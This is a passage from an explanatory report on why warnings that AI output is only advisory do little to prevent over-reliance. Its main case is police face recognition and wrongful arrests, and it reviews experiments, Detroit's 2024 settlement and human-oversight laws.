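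Patients may have lost little if the missing disclaimers worked no better than ChatGPT's standing notice, but some of the older disclaimers varied with the image. Models gave them more often with high-risk images than with low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, added one to 34 percent of all mammograms and 52 percent of the most suspicious. Because the disclaimers followed the seriousness of the disease rather than the chance that the AI was wrong, a patient could learn from them when an error would matter most, but not when one was likely.

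Sharma and colleagues could not tell why the models changed, but they found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. That would make sense if developers thought the warnings had become less necessary. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests a commercial motive, since people who see no disclaimer worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. That motive is plausible because the first-person caveats that improved people's accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study also reduced their stated desire to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

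## Why does the label change so little?

Police forces and software companies warn officers that a face match is only a lead. Writing for the ACLU, Wessler (2024) called these warnings "woefully inadequate" in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Wessler listed possible reasons they fail, including a bias towards trusting computers, poor training, pressure to close cases quickly, implicit racism and a lack of consequences for officers, but concluded that "we don't know" which is responsible.

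A force that misjudges why the label changes so little will probably choose the wrong remedy. It might retrain officers who understand the warning but have no time to act on it, or give extra time to officers who can't tell a good match from a bad one.

### The suggestion comes before the doubt

An officer who opens a match report sees a face and a name along with the warning. By the time the officer thinks about the warning, the face may already look familiar, and further evidence may seem less necessary. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* hypothesizes a similar effect, but does not demonstrate it, when software reports that an essay is 87 percent AI-written. The number may anchor the teacher's judgement, becoming its starting point before the teacher has read the essay closely.

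If this explanation is right, people should need less evidence to reach a conclusion once a machine has made a recommendation. Benk and Miller found this in a study of 290 people in the UK (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026). Participants looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked without help, others saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

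Benk and Miller measured the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes, as Howard and colleagues had done with faces. It was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation than with no help, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Tools without a recommendation did not reliably change it. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups either, so an employer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in criterion. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

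People who form their own view first should also be harder to mislead. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 41,809 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. When people had the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, who received instructions without first stating a view, rejected only 35 percent of the wrong instructions. The tasks are too different for this comparison to prove much. The people in the ten datasets also resisted good advice, switching only 34 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right.

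These experiments provide fairly good evidence that a recommendation lowers people's standards. They provide weaker evidence that it does so before people consider a warning, because none of them gave the same warning to some people before the recommendation and to others after it. In Skitka's written scenario, students had no clear preference for the computer over the gauges, which also suggests that a recommendation harms people's search for evidence more than how they weigh it.

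### Checking may not be worth it to the person who checks

A detective may understand the warning perfectly and still decide that a check is a poor use of time. A check benefits the detective only if the match is wrong, the check reveals the mistake, and the mistake would otherwise have cost the detective something. A detective who considers only these costs and benefits will check if

p × d × L > c

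where

- p is the chance that the match is wrong,
- d is the chance that a check reveals the error,
- L is the detective's own loss if the error goes undiscovered, and
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose that one match in 20 is wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, a wrongful arrest costs the detective 40 hours of wasted work and explanations, and a check takes 3 hours. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 hour. The detective would lose two hours on average by checking, and so makes no check. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others fixed, before a check paid off:

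| | Example | Needed for a check to pay off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the match is wrong (p) | 0.05 | More than 0.15 |
| Chance that a check reveals the error (d) | 0.5 | Impossible, since even 1 gives a gain of only 2 hours |
| Detective's own loss (L) | 40 hours | More than 120 hours |
| Cost of the check (c) | 3 hours | Less than 1 hour |

A standing label can change the decision to check only if readers learn something from it or fear the consequences of ignoring it, because it does not make a check quicker or more likely to reveal an error. A detective who thought that one match in 100 was wrong might start checking after learning that the true figure was one in five. A label could also raise L if officers expected to be punished for ignoring it, or expected a judge to reject the warrant. But an officer who already knows that matches can be wrong, and has never seen anyone punished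 for trusting one, has no new reason to check.

Under the rule, a check can also benefit other people even when it isn't worth a detective's time. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days (2,064 hours) in jail. If every undiscovered error jailed an innocent person for that long, a three-hour check would prevent about 52 hours of wrongful imprisonment on average (0.05 × 0.5 × 2,064). Most detectives presumably care about jailing innocent people, so their real L includes more than the hours they would waste. The rule also leaves out that a check can help when the match is right, by producing evidence for a trial.

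*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of reasoning in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one, and a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time named one of them. The researchers always called its answer a "suggestion" and stressed that participants could reject it. Everyone therefore had something close to an advisory-only label, while the effort and rewards of checking varied.

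People followed more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily find the exit themselves. In the largest mazes, they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route was highlighted, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of directions, which took more effort to follow, did no better than the suggestion alone. When the highlighting changed colour where the route crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion.

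The researchers also varied the reward, paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they solved. People over-relied less when they stood to earn 50 cents. Reliance therefore changed with the effort and reward of checking while the label stayed the same. But little was at stake, and every maze had a provable answer. The highlighted route also always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas a match report doesn't show a detective when the match is wrong.

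Other results fit less well with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose from a mistake. Skitka's students needed only a glance at a gauge to check an instruction, and they still followed most of the wrong ones, although even a glance took some attention away from the joystick task. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues made accountable performed no better, though accountability should have given them more to lose from a mistake. The accountability may have been too mild to matter in a simulator.

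Researchers also disagree about whether people choose to over-rely. Vasconcelos and colleagues call it a "strategic choice", whereas *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as typically unintentional. These views are closer than they sound, because Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the downsides subconsciously. A detective who has stopped checking after 20 good leads may never have decided to stop, even though the habit formed because checking had rarely helped.

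### People cannot tell the machine's mistakes from its right answers

A warning to be careful helps only if the reader can tell when to be careful. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this with signal detection theory, which Howard and colleagues used for faces. Here the task is to recognise the machine's errors, and sensitivity is how well a person does this.

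Berger and colleagues applied the idea to advice. They used the same formulas, with H as the share of right suggestions that people follow and F as the share of wrong suggestions that they follow. A higher criterion means a person is more reluctant to take advice.

When people disagreed with the AI in the ten datasets, they followed 34 percent of its right suggestions and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Those two figures give a sensitivity of about 0.43, where zero would mean that they could not tell good advice from bad at all. The table holds sensitivity at that level in the first four rows and changes only the person's caution. The last row imagines a person with much higher sensitivity:

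| | Sensitivity | Criterion | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusting | 0.43 | −0.50 | 76% | 61% |
| Neutral | 0.43 | 0 | 59% | 41% |
| Cautious, as in the ten datasets | 0.43 | 0.63 | 34% | 20% |
| Very cautious | 0.43 | 1.00 | 22% | 11% |
| Neutral, but better at spotting errors | 2.00 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

A warning that only makes people more cautious moves them down the first four rows. They follow less of the wrong advice, but also less of the right advice. To reach the last row, they need evidence that helps them tell the machine's mistakes from its right answers, and a label that appears on every answer doesn't provide any.

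Greater caution can still be worthwhile. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues studied, the AI was right about 62 percent of the time. Moving from the neutral row to the cautious one would mean that, per 100 disagreements, people miss about 15 more right suggestions and follow about 8 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if following a wrong suggestion is more than about twice as harmful as missing a right one, which could easily be the case when the decision is whether to arrest someone.

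According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training can all keep sensitivity low. Robert Williams's match report, for example, was poorly designed because it left out the similarity score and the other candidates.

But more information does not always help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some people saw only its overall advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When people saw the assessments agree, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made no difference.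 They treated agreement as proof that the advice was right. A detective might do the same when a witness picks the man the software picked.

People can judge a system's overall reliability well but still judge its individual answers poorly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants correctly estimated that a helpful assistant made fewer false statements than unhelpful ones. Similarly, a detective might know that one in five matches is wrong but not whether a particular match is wrong.

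The best evidence that a general warning can work comes from a task in which people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI consistently gave the wrong answer for one type of sample. In one experiment, 198 people first read that AI can reduce human error, and half of them also read that it is "not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations.

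While they had the AI's advice, people who read the warning misclassified about 17 percent of the samples the AI got wrong, and people who did not read it misclassified about 30 percent. The warning did not make people noticeably worse on the samples the AI got right, so caution does not always make people do worse when the advice is good. These participants could do the task well without help, so they lost nothing by ignoring the AI.

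In another of the experiments, people who weren't told how accurate the AI was later estimated its error rate at 22 percent, close to the truth, but they still made more mistakes than people who had read that it was wrong 20 percent of the time. The warning seems to have worked more by making people check for themselves than by correcting their beliefs about the AI. Even so, in a third experiment with 243 people, those who had the AI and the warning made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

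This result also fits the rule that people check when checking takes little effort, since a glance at the cells was quick and nearly always revealed the mistake. Similarly, Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer helped people with logic questions but not with estimating beans they couldn't count. A label therefore seems most likely to work where the reader can easily verify the answer, which is often possible for a detective with access to phone records but usually not for a reviewer looking at a blurred image.

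### The caveat gets lost and closed cases get rewarded

In the experiments, the warning went directly to the person making the decision. In a police force, several people may handle a match before an arrest, and each can leave out the warning. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a software result became a statement that somebody had "recognized" her.

The caveat can also disappear when an officer applies for a warrant. In an Indiana case that Wessler describes, a detective obtained an arrest warrant by writing that the software had been used to "positively identify the female suspect". A judge reading this would have seen an identification, which the usual warning rules out. In Randal Quran Reid's case, the warning was in the police agency's contract with Clearview AI, and the contract required officers to do further research. Officers who apply for warrants may never read such a contract.

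An officer also has a reason to drop the caveat, because a warrant request is more persuasive without it. If a force judges detectives by how many cases they close, they have less reason to check, because clearing the suspect reopens the case. Suppose this sets the detective in the earlier example back 20 hours. The benefit of finding an error then falls from 40 hours to 20, and the expected gain from a check falls from one hour to half an hour (0.05 × 0.5 × 20).

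Managers can weaken a label without mentioning it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative encourage over-reliance by signalling that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. A supervisor who signs every warrant request that is based on a match sends that signal, whatever the policy requires.

The loss of the caveat is well documented in individual cases, but the effect of rewards is not. Wessler mentions the incentive to close cases only as a possibility, and the investigations of wrongful arrests did not compare police forces that put more or less pressure on detectives. Organisations also cannot be the whole cause, because volunteers in experiments over-relied on AI output without a caseload or a supervisor, and the officer in Nijeer Parks's case had received the warning directly.

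### The moral crumple zone

An institution might keep a label that does not prevent mistakes because the label settles who is to blame for them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person with limited control over an automated system is blamed when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the blame placed on the person protects the system.

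One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that this account hid the roles of the control room's designers, managers who had put off repairs, and regulators who had neglected maintenance.

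If police labels serve the same purpose, we would expect institutions to point to them after a failure and show little interest in whether they work. After wrongful arrests, the Michigan State Police and the sheriff's office in Pinellas County did emphasise the investigators' duty to corroborate a match, and few departments keep records that would show how often officers do so. An institution that sincerely believed in its label might behave the same way, but Elish's argument does not require bad faith. She writes that a moral crumple zone can form accidentally.

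The comparison with Three Mile Island is imperfect because the operators there couldn't see the water level, while the detectives who arrested Robert Williams and Jalil Richardson could have found out where each man was at the time of the crime. Elish's idea fits a reviewer better, because a police force may hold the reviewer responsible for catching errors in images too poor for anyone to judge.

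The person closest to the mistake has not always been blamed, either. Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective failed, and Jacksonville prosecutors did not put the deputy who arrested Nick on their list of unreliable officers. In both cases, the innocent suspect suffered most of the harm.

This makes blame a weaker explanation of what officers do. Under the cost rule, officers who expected to be blamed for a wrongful arrest would have a larger L and would check more often. The moral crumple zone explains why institutions keep labels more convincingly than it explains why officers disregard them.

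### Automation bias or careless policing?

In all of these explanations, the machine's involvement matters. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* disputes this, arguing that the police, not the software, usually make the mistake. On this view, the same detectives would have neglected an alibi if the name had come from an anonymous caller. A related possibility is tunnel vision, in which investigators settle on a suspect early, look for evidence against that person and discount everything else.

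Some of the evidence supports the objection. Police jailed Jason Vernau even though the software had identified him correctly, and the detectives in Christopher Gatlin's case pressed an unsure witness.

The evidence for automation bias is less direct. The officers who described uncorroborated matches as certain may have believed they were, but they may also have chosen strong words to justify an arrest. Howard and colleagues found that a suggestion influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. If detectives react the same way, the problem is more that they readily accept any suggestion than that they especially trust machines.

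Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias has technical, psychological, social and organisational causes that can act together. They point out that proving it affected a particular decision would require knowing what the person would have decided without it, which is impossible for many decisions.

Researchers could better distinguish careless policing from automation bias by giving detectives realistic case files that differed only in where the suspect's name came from, such as a face search, an anonymous tip or a colleague who thought he recognised the man. They would tell the detectives that all the sources were equally reliable, then record which checks each detective asked for before seeking a warrant. Detectives should skip checks equally often whatever the source if carelessness is the cause, but more often after a face search if automation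 bias is. Adding the usual warning to half of the face search files would also test the label's effect.

Researchers could also compare real arrests that began with a face match with similar arrests that began with a tip. If police had no independent evidence in 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, a study would need about 290 arrests of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only about 16 wrongful arrests that began with a face match are known, and nobody has compared them with similar arrests that began another way. These cases show that officers relied on wrong matches, but not that they did so because a machine had produced the matches.

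If detectives turned out to be just as careless with tips, a warning about software would be too narrow, and police forces would need the same corroboration rule for every lead. Carelessness would still be more dangerous with face recognition, because the quick checks that would often clear someone named by an anonymous caller can fail to clear a lookalike.

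## What limits over-reliance better than a label?

An officer who reads a label still sees the same match at the same time and can act on it in the same ways. Other measures change the information that comes with the machine's answer, make people judge the evidence before they see the answer, or restrict what they may do afterwards. Detroit has set detailed limits on what its officers may do with a match. It began with little more than a label, so its history gives a rough idea of what stricter rules add.

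### Detroit's first policy

The Detroit Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition*, which took effect in September 2019, required every match report to present the result "only as an investigative lead". The detective had to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation", but the policy did not specify what that investigation had to find.

The policy also imposed rules that limited face searches to violent crimes and serious home invasions, required two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on each lead, and made misuse punishable by dismissal. The Detroit Police Department (2024) concluded in a slide presentation that its current policy would have prevented Robert Williams's arrest. That is probably true, because a shop theft would not have qualified for a search.

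But these rules were all in force when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in February 2023. Carjacking qualified for a search, and the extra signatures added little protection because everyone who signed was judging the same faces.

Detroit tightened its rules that August, after Woodruff sued. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the police chief barred the use of face-search images in photo lineups and said two captains would have to review arrest warrants in these cases. The Detroit Police Department's revised policy (2023) required officers to establish probable cause by means other than face recognition. Its examples were not limited to DNA and phone data but included eyewitness testimony. A detective could therefore still have met the requirement by holding a lineup that included the matched person.

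### What the 2024 settlement requires

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement that closed this gap. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) includes the full agreement. Many of its rules address a specific failure in an earlier case:

| What went wrong | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police arrested Woodruff and Michael Oliver on a match and a lineup | An arrest or warrant request needs additional independent, reliable evidence |
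| A match led straight to a lineup | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| A consultant who had only seen a video picked Williams | Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup |
| A detective told the consultant about the match | Officers may not tell a witness that they used face recognition |
| Williams's match report gave no sign of how doubtful the match was | The report must list defects in the probe image and say how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database |
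| The warrant request called the match a "hit" | The detective must attach the match report to the request |

The settlement also requires lineups to be double-blind and sequential. The officer who runs the lineup does not know which photograph shows the suspect, and so cannot steer the witness as the detectives steered Michael Feldman towards Christopher Gatlin. The witness sees one photograph at a time, which makes it harder to compare all six and choose the closest match. Detroit had already adopted this method by March 2024, according to a Detroit Police Department presentation to its civilian oversight board.

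A blind officer does not help, however, if a face search has picked an innocent person because they look like the culprit. The lineup policy may even make this problem worse, because it tells officers to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, and those might be the only fillers who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. Requiring independent evidence before the lineup is therefore the more important protection against what the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* calls "a rigged lineup".

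The match report now includes a case-specific caveat, as described in the discussion of disclaimers. It must mention any poor light, low resolution, awkward angle or partly hidden face, all of which make a wrong match more likely. Attaching the report to the warrant request also lets a magistrate see the list, even if the detective describes the match as an identification.

Before an arrest, the detective must record any further evidence on a form with boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records and other sources. Two commanding officers then approve or deny the arrest. They could sign without much thought, as supervisors have done before, but the form at least gives them evidence besides a face to consider. The "witness statements" box could cover anything from a detailed account by someone who knows the suspect to a stranger's vague description.

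### How much a corroboration rule could help

The earlier example of 1,000 lineups with lookalikes shows roughly what Detroit's rule could achieve. Suppose police also need phone records that place the suspect near the scene. As before, the records place 80 percent of culprits and 2 percent of innocent suspects there, whether or not the witness picks them.

| What police need for an arrest | Culprits arrested | Innocent people arrested |
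|---|---:|---:|
| Match and lineup | 288 | 234 |
| Match, lineup and phone records | 230 | 5 |

The rule prevents the arrest of 229 innocent people, but 58 culprits also avoid arrest, at least until police find other evidence. Few people would object to that trade-off. The rule would do more harm in cases with no phone records, DNA or other independent evidence, because police could not arrest even a guilty suspect.

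A rule of this kind also changes the detective's incentives. A detective who skips the check can still get an arrest if there is only a label, but not if commanders enforce the rule. That gives the detective a much stronger reason to check than a warning that the match might be wrong.

### Fewer searches in Detroit

Detroit's police have used face recognition much less since the rules became stricter. The figures below come from BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* and the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025):

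| Year | Searches | Possible matches |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 100 | 40 |
| 2024 | 28 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The police department's presentation gives slightly different totals of 102 searches for 2023 and 27 for 2024. On either count, searches fell by about 91 percent between 2023 and 2025. The department told BridgeDetroit that the policy changes led to the decline.

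The settlement cannot be the only cause, since searches were already falling before 2023 and the rules became stricter in August 2023. The department also stopped paying for its own software in 2022 and now uses the state police's system. It says its reports include searches the state runs for it. BridgeDetroit has asked the state police for their count, which would allow a check on that claim.

These figures show that officers search less, but not that they judge possible matches any better. Suppose one in five possible matches is wrong and officers arrest someone on half of the wrong ones. The 40 possible matches in 2023 would then have led to four wrongful arrests, and the single possible match in 2025 to an expected 0.1. Wrongful arrests would have fallen by more than 97 percent even if officers were as careless as before.

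The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) reports no searches that broke policy that year up to 28 December. This is also weak evidence of better judgement, because the figure covers searches rather than arrests, and only one search produced a lead that an officer could have misused. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many arrests or convictions face recognition has led to.

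Using a risky tool less often still benefits people who might have been wrongly arrested. But if four in five possible matches were right, detectives also lost about 31 correct leads a year when the number fell from 40 to one. They may have solved those cases in other ways or not at all, and the published figures don't show which.

The settlement required an audit that could show how officers behaved before the rules changed. Within 180 days, the department had to review every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, record the independent evidence for each, and tell prosecutors about those that had none. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the department had completed the audit, but could not immediately summarize the findings. If published, the findings would show what share of a police force's arrests after a match had no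 other support, a figure the national record lacks.

The federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Until then, the department may not weaken the new protections, and Williams's lawyers can ask a judge to act if the department breaks the agreement. A police chief can usually change a label or an internal rule without having to answer to a court.

Much can still go wrong when a police force relies on a warning and several layers of review, as New York's does. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025, after police used face recognition to investigate a case of public lewdness. Williams, who spent two days in custody, told reporters that he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and that police had been looking for a man who was 5 feet 6. In November 2026, the city's police watchdog reported gaps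 in training, oversight and record keeping. But New York runs thousands of searches a year, so it would probably have more wrongful arrests than Detroit even if its officers were as careful as Detroit's.

### Judging the evidence before seeing the suggestion

Detroit's rules take effect after an examiner has chosen a candidate. Forensic scientists have developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking to protect the examiner's own judgement. As Itiel Dror and colleagues described it in 2015, the examiner first studies the trace from the crime scene and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The examiner must record and justify any later change to the notes.

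The order matters because people can find features in a blurred image once they know what to look for. The fingerprint examiners described earlier were more willing to accept a poor print when they saw it beside another person's. If they had first written down that the print was too poor to use, they would have had to explain why they changed their minds.

A police force could apply the same idea to a face search in several steps:

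1. The reviewer describes the probe image and decides whether it is good enough before running the search.
2. The software shows the candidates in random order, without scores.
3. The reviewer chooses a candidate, or none, and records the reasons.
4. A second reviewer gets the whole list without learning what the first one chose.

The case for shuffling the list is stronger than the case for hiding the scores, because rank affected people's choices in the experiments described earlier but scores did not. Scores also carry useful information, so a force might show them after the reviewer has chosen.

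Under Detroit's facial recognition policy, an examiner who finds a lead must "corroborate" it with a second examiner, who therefore knows which candidate the first one favoured. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, another person's suggestion swayed people about as much as a computer's. A second examiner who started with the full list would provide a better check, although both examiners could still pick the same innocent person if the resemblance was strong enough.

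Shuffling the candidates slows reviewers down because they can no longer start with the likeliest faces. The two searches in the Robert Williams case returned 243 candidates each, and reviewing one such list at 20 seconds per face would take 81 minutes. Reviewing only the top 20, in random order, would take less than seven minutes, but it would miss anyone ranked lower, such as the person one algorithm ranked 42nd in the National Academies' demonstration.

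The evidence for the full procedure is also indirect, because the fingerprint experiments do not show how many mistakes a face search with shuffled results and no scores would prevent.

Before the software suggests a suspect, a detective can write down what is already known about the culprit, even without being able to guess a name. In the Trevis Williams case, that would have included a height of 5 feet 6. Having to compare each candidate with that list would make an eight-inch difference in height harder to overlook.

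### Answering before the machine does

Researchers outside forensic science have tested more directly whether it matters if people see advice before or after making a judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a series of defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its assessment before making their own judgement and others saw it afterwards. Wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

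This fits the idea that a suggestion changes how people look at the evidence. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to record a person's own answer before showing the machine's. People can still change a right answer to a wrong one, as the doctors who used CORA did 23 times after first answering alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may also make people more stubborn when they are wrong. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people mostly rejected the AI's corrections. The best order therefore depends on how good the AI is and which mistakes matter most. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial benefited from AI advice in either order.

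Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested answering first alongside two other ways to make people think, in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. A simulated AI suggested replacements, and some of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers compared ordinary explanations of the AI's advice with three designs that interrupted people's usual habit of accepting it:

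- People answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People had to wait before the advice appeared.
- People saw the advice only if they asked for it.

Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. They helped people who enjoy difficult thinking more than people who don't. This is a drawback for an employer, who needs the measure to work for all staff, especially those least inclined to check.

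People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that chooses features by how much customers like them would tend to reject the ones that work. An employer can require an unpopular design, but staff may find ways around it. For instance, staff who must answer before seeing the machine's advice may enter anything to make it appear, and the requirement is useful only if they put some thought into that first answer.

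### Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing

Showing people the reasons for a machine's answer can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though it seems like a natural way to help them catch mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Some answers were right and others wrong, and they came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

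| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |

The explanations in this experiment were supporting details of the kind chatbots normally give, and did not necessarily reflect how the chatbot had reached its answer. People may have taken a fluent explanation as a sign of expertise without examining it. Those who saw explanations or sources were more confident in their answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, so added detail can also lead people to stop inquiring early.

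Explanations did reduce people's reliance on wrong answers when they contained a visible contradiction, compared with consistent explanations or none. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and also treated contradictions as a warning sign. But Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally in chatbots' answers, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways. A better chatbot may also contradict itself less often, which would leave readers without this clue on the answers it still gets wrong.

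The result for sources is more encouraging than CORA's, where doctors often gave up a right answer because a source seemed to support a wrong one. Both results make sense if people are reading the sources. They can spot a mistake when a source contradicts the machine's answer, but find the mistake more convincing when the source seems to support it.

Explanations do not seem to help much on average. A 2024 meta-analysis described by Vicente and Matute found that adding them made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. That average may include both helpful and harmful explanations. The highlighted maze routes described earlier let people see at a glance that the AI was wrong, but most readers can't tell whether a plausible paragraph about an unfamiliar subject is wrong just by reading it.

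A simpler change is to state the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In an experiment with 175 people, Vicente and Matute told one group that an AI system was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time. The group given the error rate was less likely to follow wrong advice. They also picked up less of the AI's bias, which the researchers measured by having people classify more samples afterward without the AI.

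Earlier experiments by Kim and Song found no difference between the two ways of stating the figure, so the effect may depend on the task. Most police forces also could not truthfully print "one lead in five is wrong" on a match report, because they do not record which leads turned out to be wrong.

### When people and AI do worse together

Even a measure that reduces over-reliance may not improve the final decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, drew on 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

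People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image, and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing.

A small example shows how a capable person can make a good machine worse. Suppose that a machine answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated:

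| | Share of questions |
|---|---:|
| Both right | 72% |
| Only the machine right | 18% |
| Only the person right | 8% |
| Both wrong | 2% |

A person who chose correctly in every disagreement would score 98 percent, but one who settled each disagreement with a coin toss would score 85 percent (72 + 26 ÷ 2), which is worse than the machine alone. To equal the machine, the person would have to choose correctly in 69 percent of disagreements (18 ÷ 26).

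The meta-analysis has limits as a guide to policy. Its experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. If AI has since overtaken people on more of these tasks, human review may now lower accuracy on more of them. The analysis also compares each human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, which an institution may not be able to identify in advance. And it measures overall performance, whereas a police force should care far more about arresting the wrong person than about missing a lead.

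For most decisions in these experiments, the person and the machine also judged much the same evidence. A detective who checks phone records or calls the suspect's employer adds evidence the machine never had. At three hours each, checks on all 40 of Detroit's possible matches in 2023 would have taken one detective 120 hours, or about three weeks.

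## Can the law make the human decision a real one?

Three weeks of a detective's time is not much for a city the size of Detroit, but most police forces can choose whether to spend it. Detroit has less choice because a federal court can enforce its settlement. Elsewhere, legislators and judges have tried to turn the advisory-only label into a legal duty, usually by forbidding officials to act on a machine's output alone or by requiring a human to make the final decision.

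### Complying on paper

A rule that a match may not be the "sole basis" for an arrest requires the officer to have other evidence, but rarely specifies how strong that evidence must be. A witness picking out a lookalike is much weaker evidence than phone records that place the suspect near the scene, but either one satisfies the rule.

An official can comply with a rule that requires a human decision by simply signing off on the AI's recommendation. One who approves 200 recommendations in four hours spends an average of 72 seconds on each, yet all 200 still formally count as human decisions. The rule establishes who is responsible for a decision, but not what that person must review before making it.

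Both kinds of rule are common in government. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State lets its agencies use face recognition in some high-impact decisions, but only with "meaningful human review".

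Lawmakers use the word "meaningful" to try to rule out approvals given without real review. Washington's statute defines the term as review by trained people who have the authority to change the decision, but a trained supervisor with that authority could still approve a match after glancing at two photographs.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that such policies can make matters worse. The argument has five steps:

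1. Governments adopt algorithms to make decisions more accurate and consistent, but algorithms can be wrong or biased, and they apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances differ.
2. Policymakers try to get the benefits without the risks by having a person oversee each decision. They then treat that person's presence as a reason to permit the algorithm.
3. This protects the public only if people can do the job, and most research suggests that they cannot do it reliably.
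4. The policy therefore makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt without fixing its faults.
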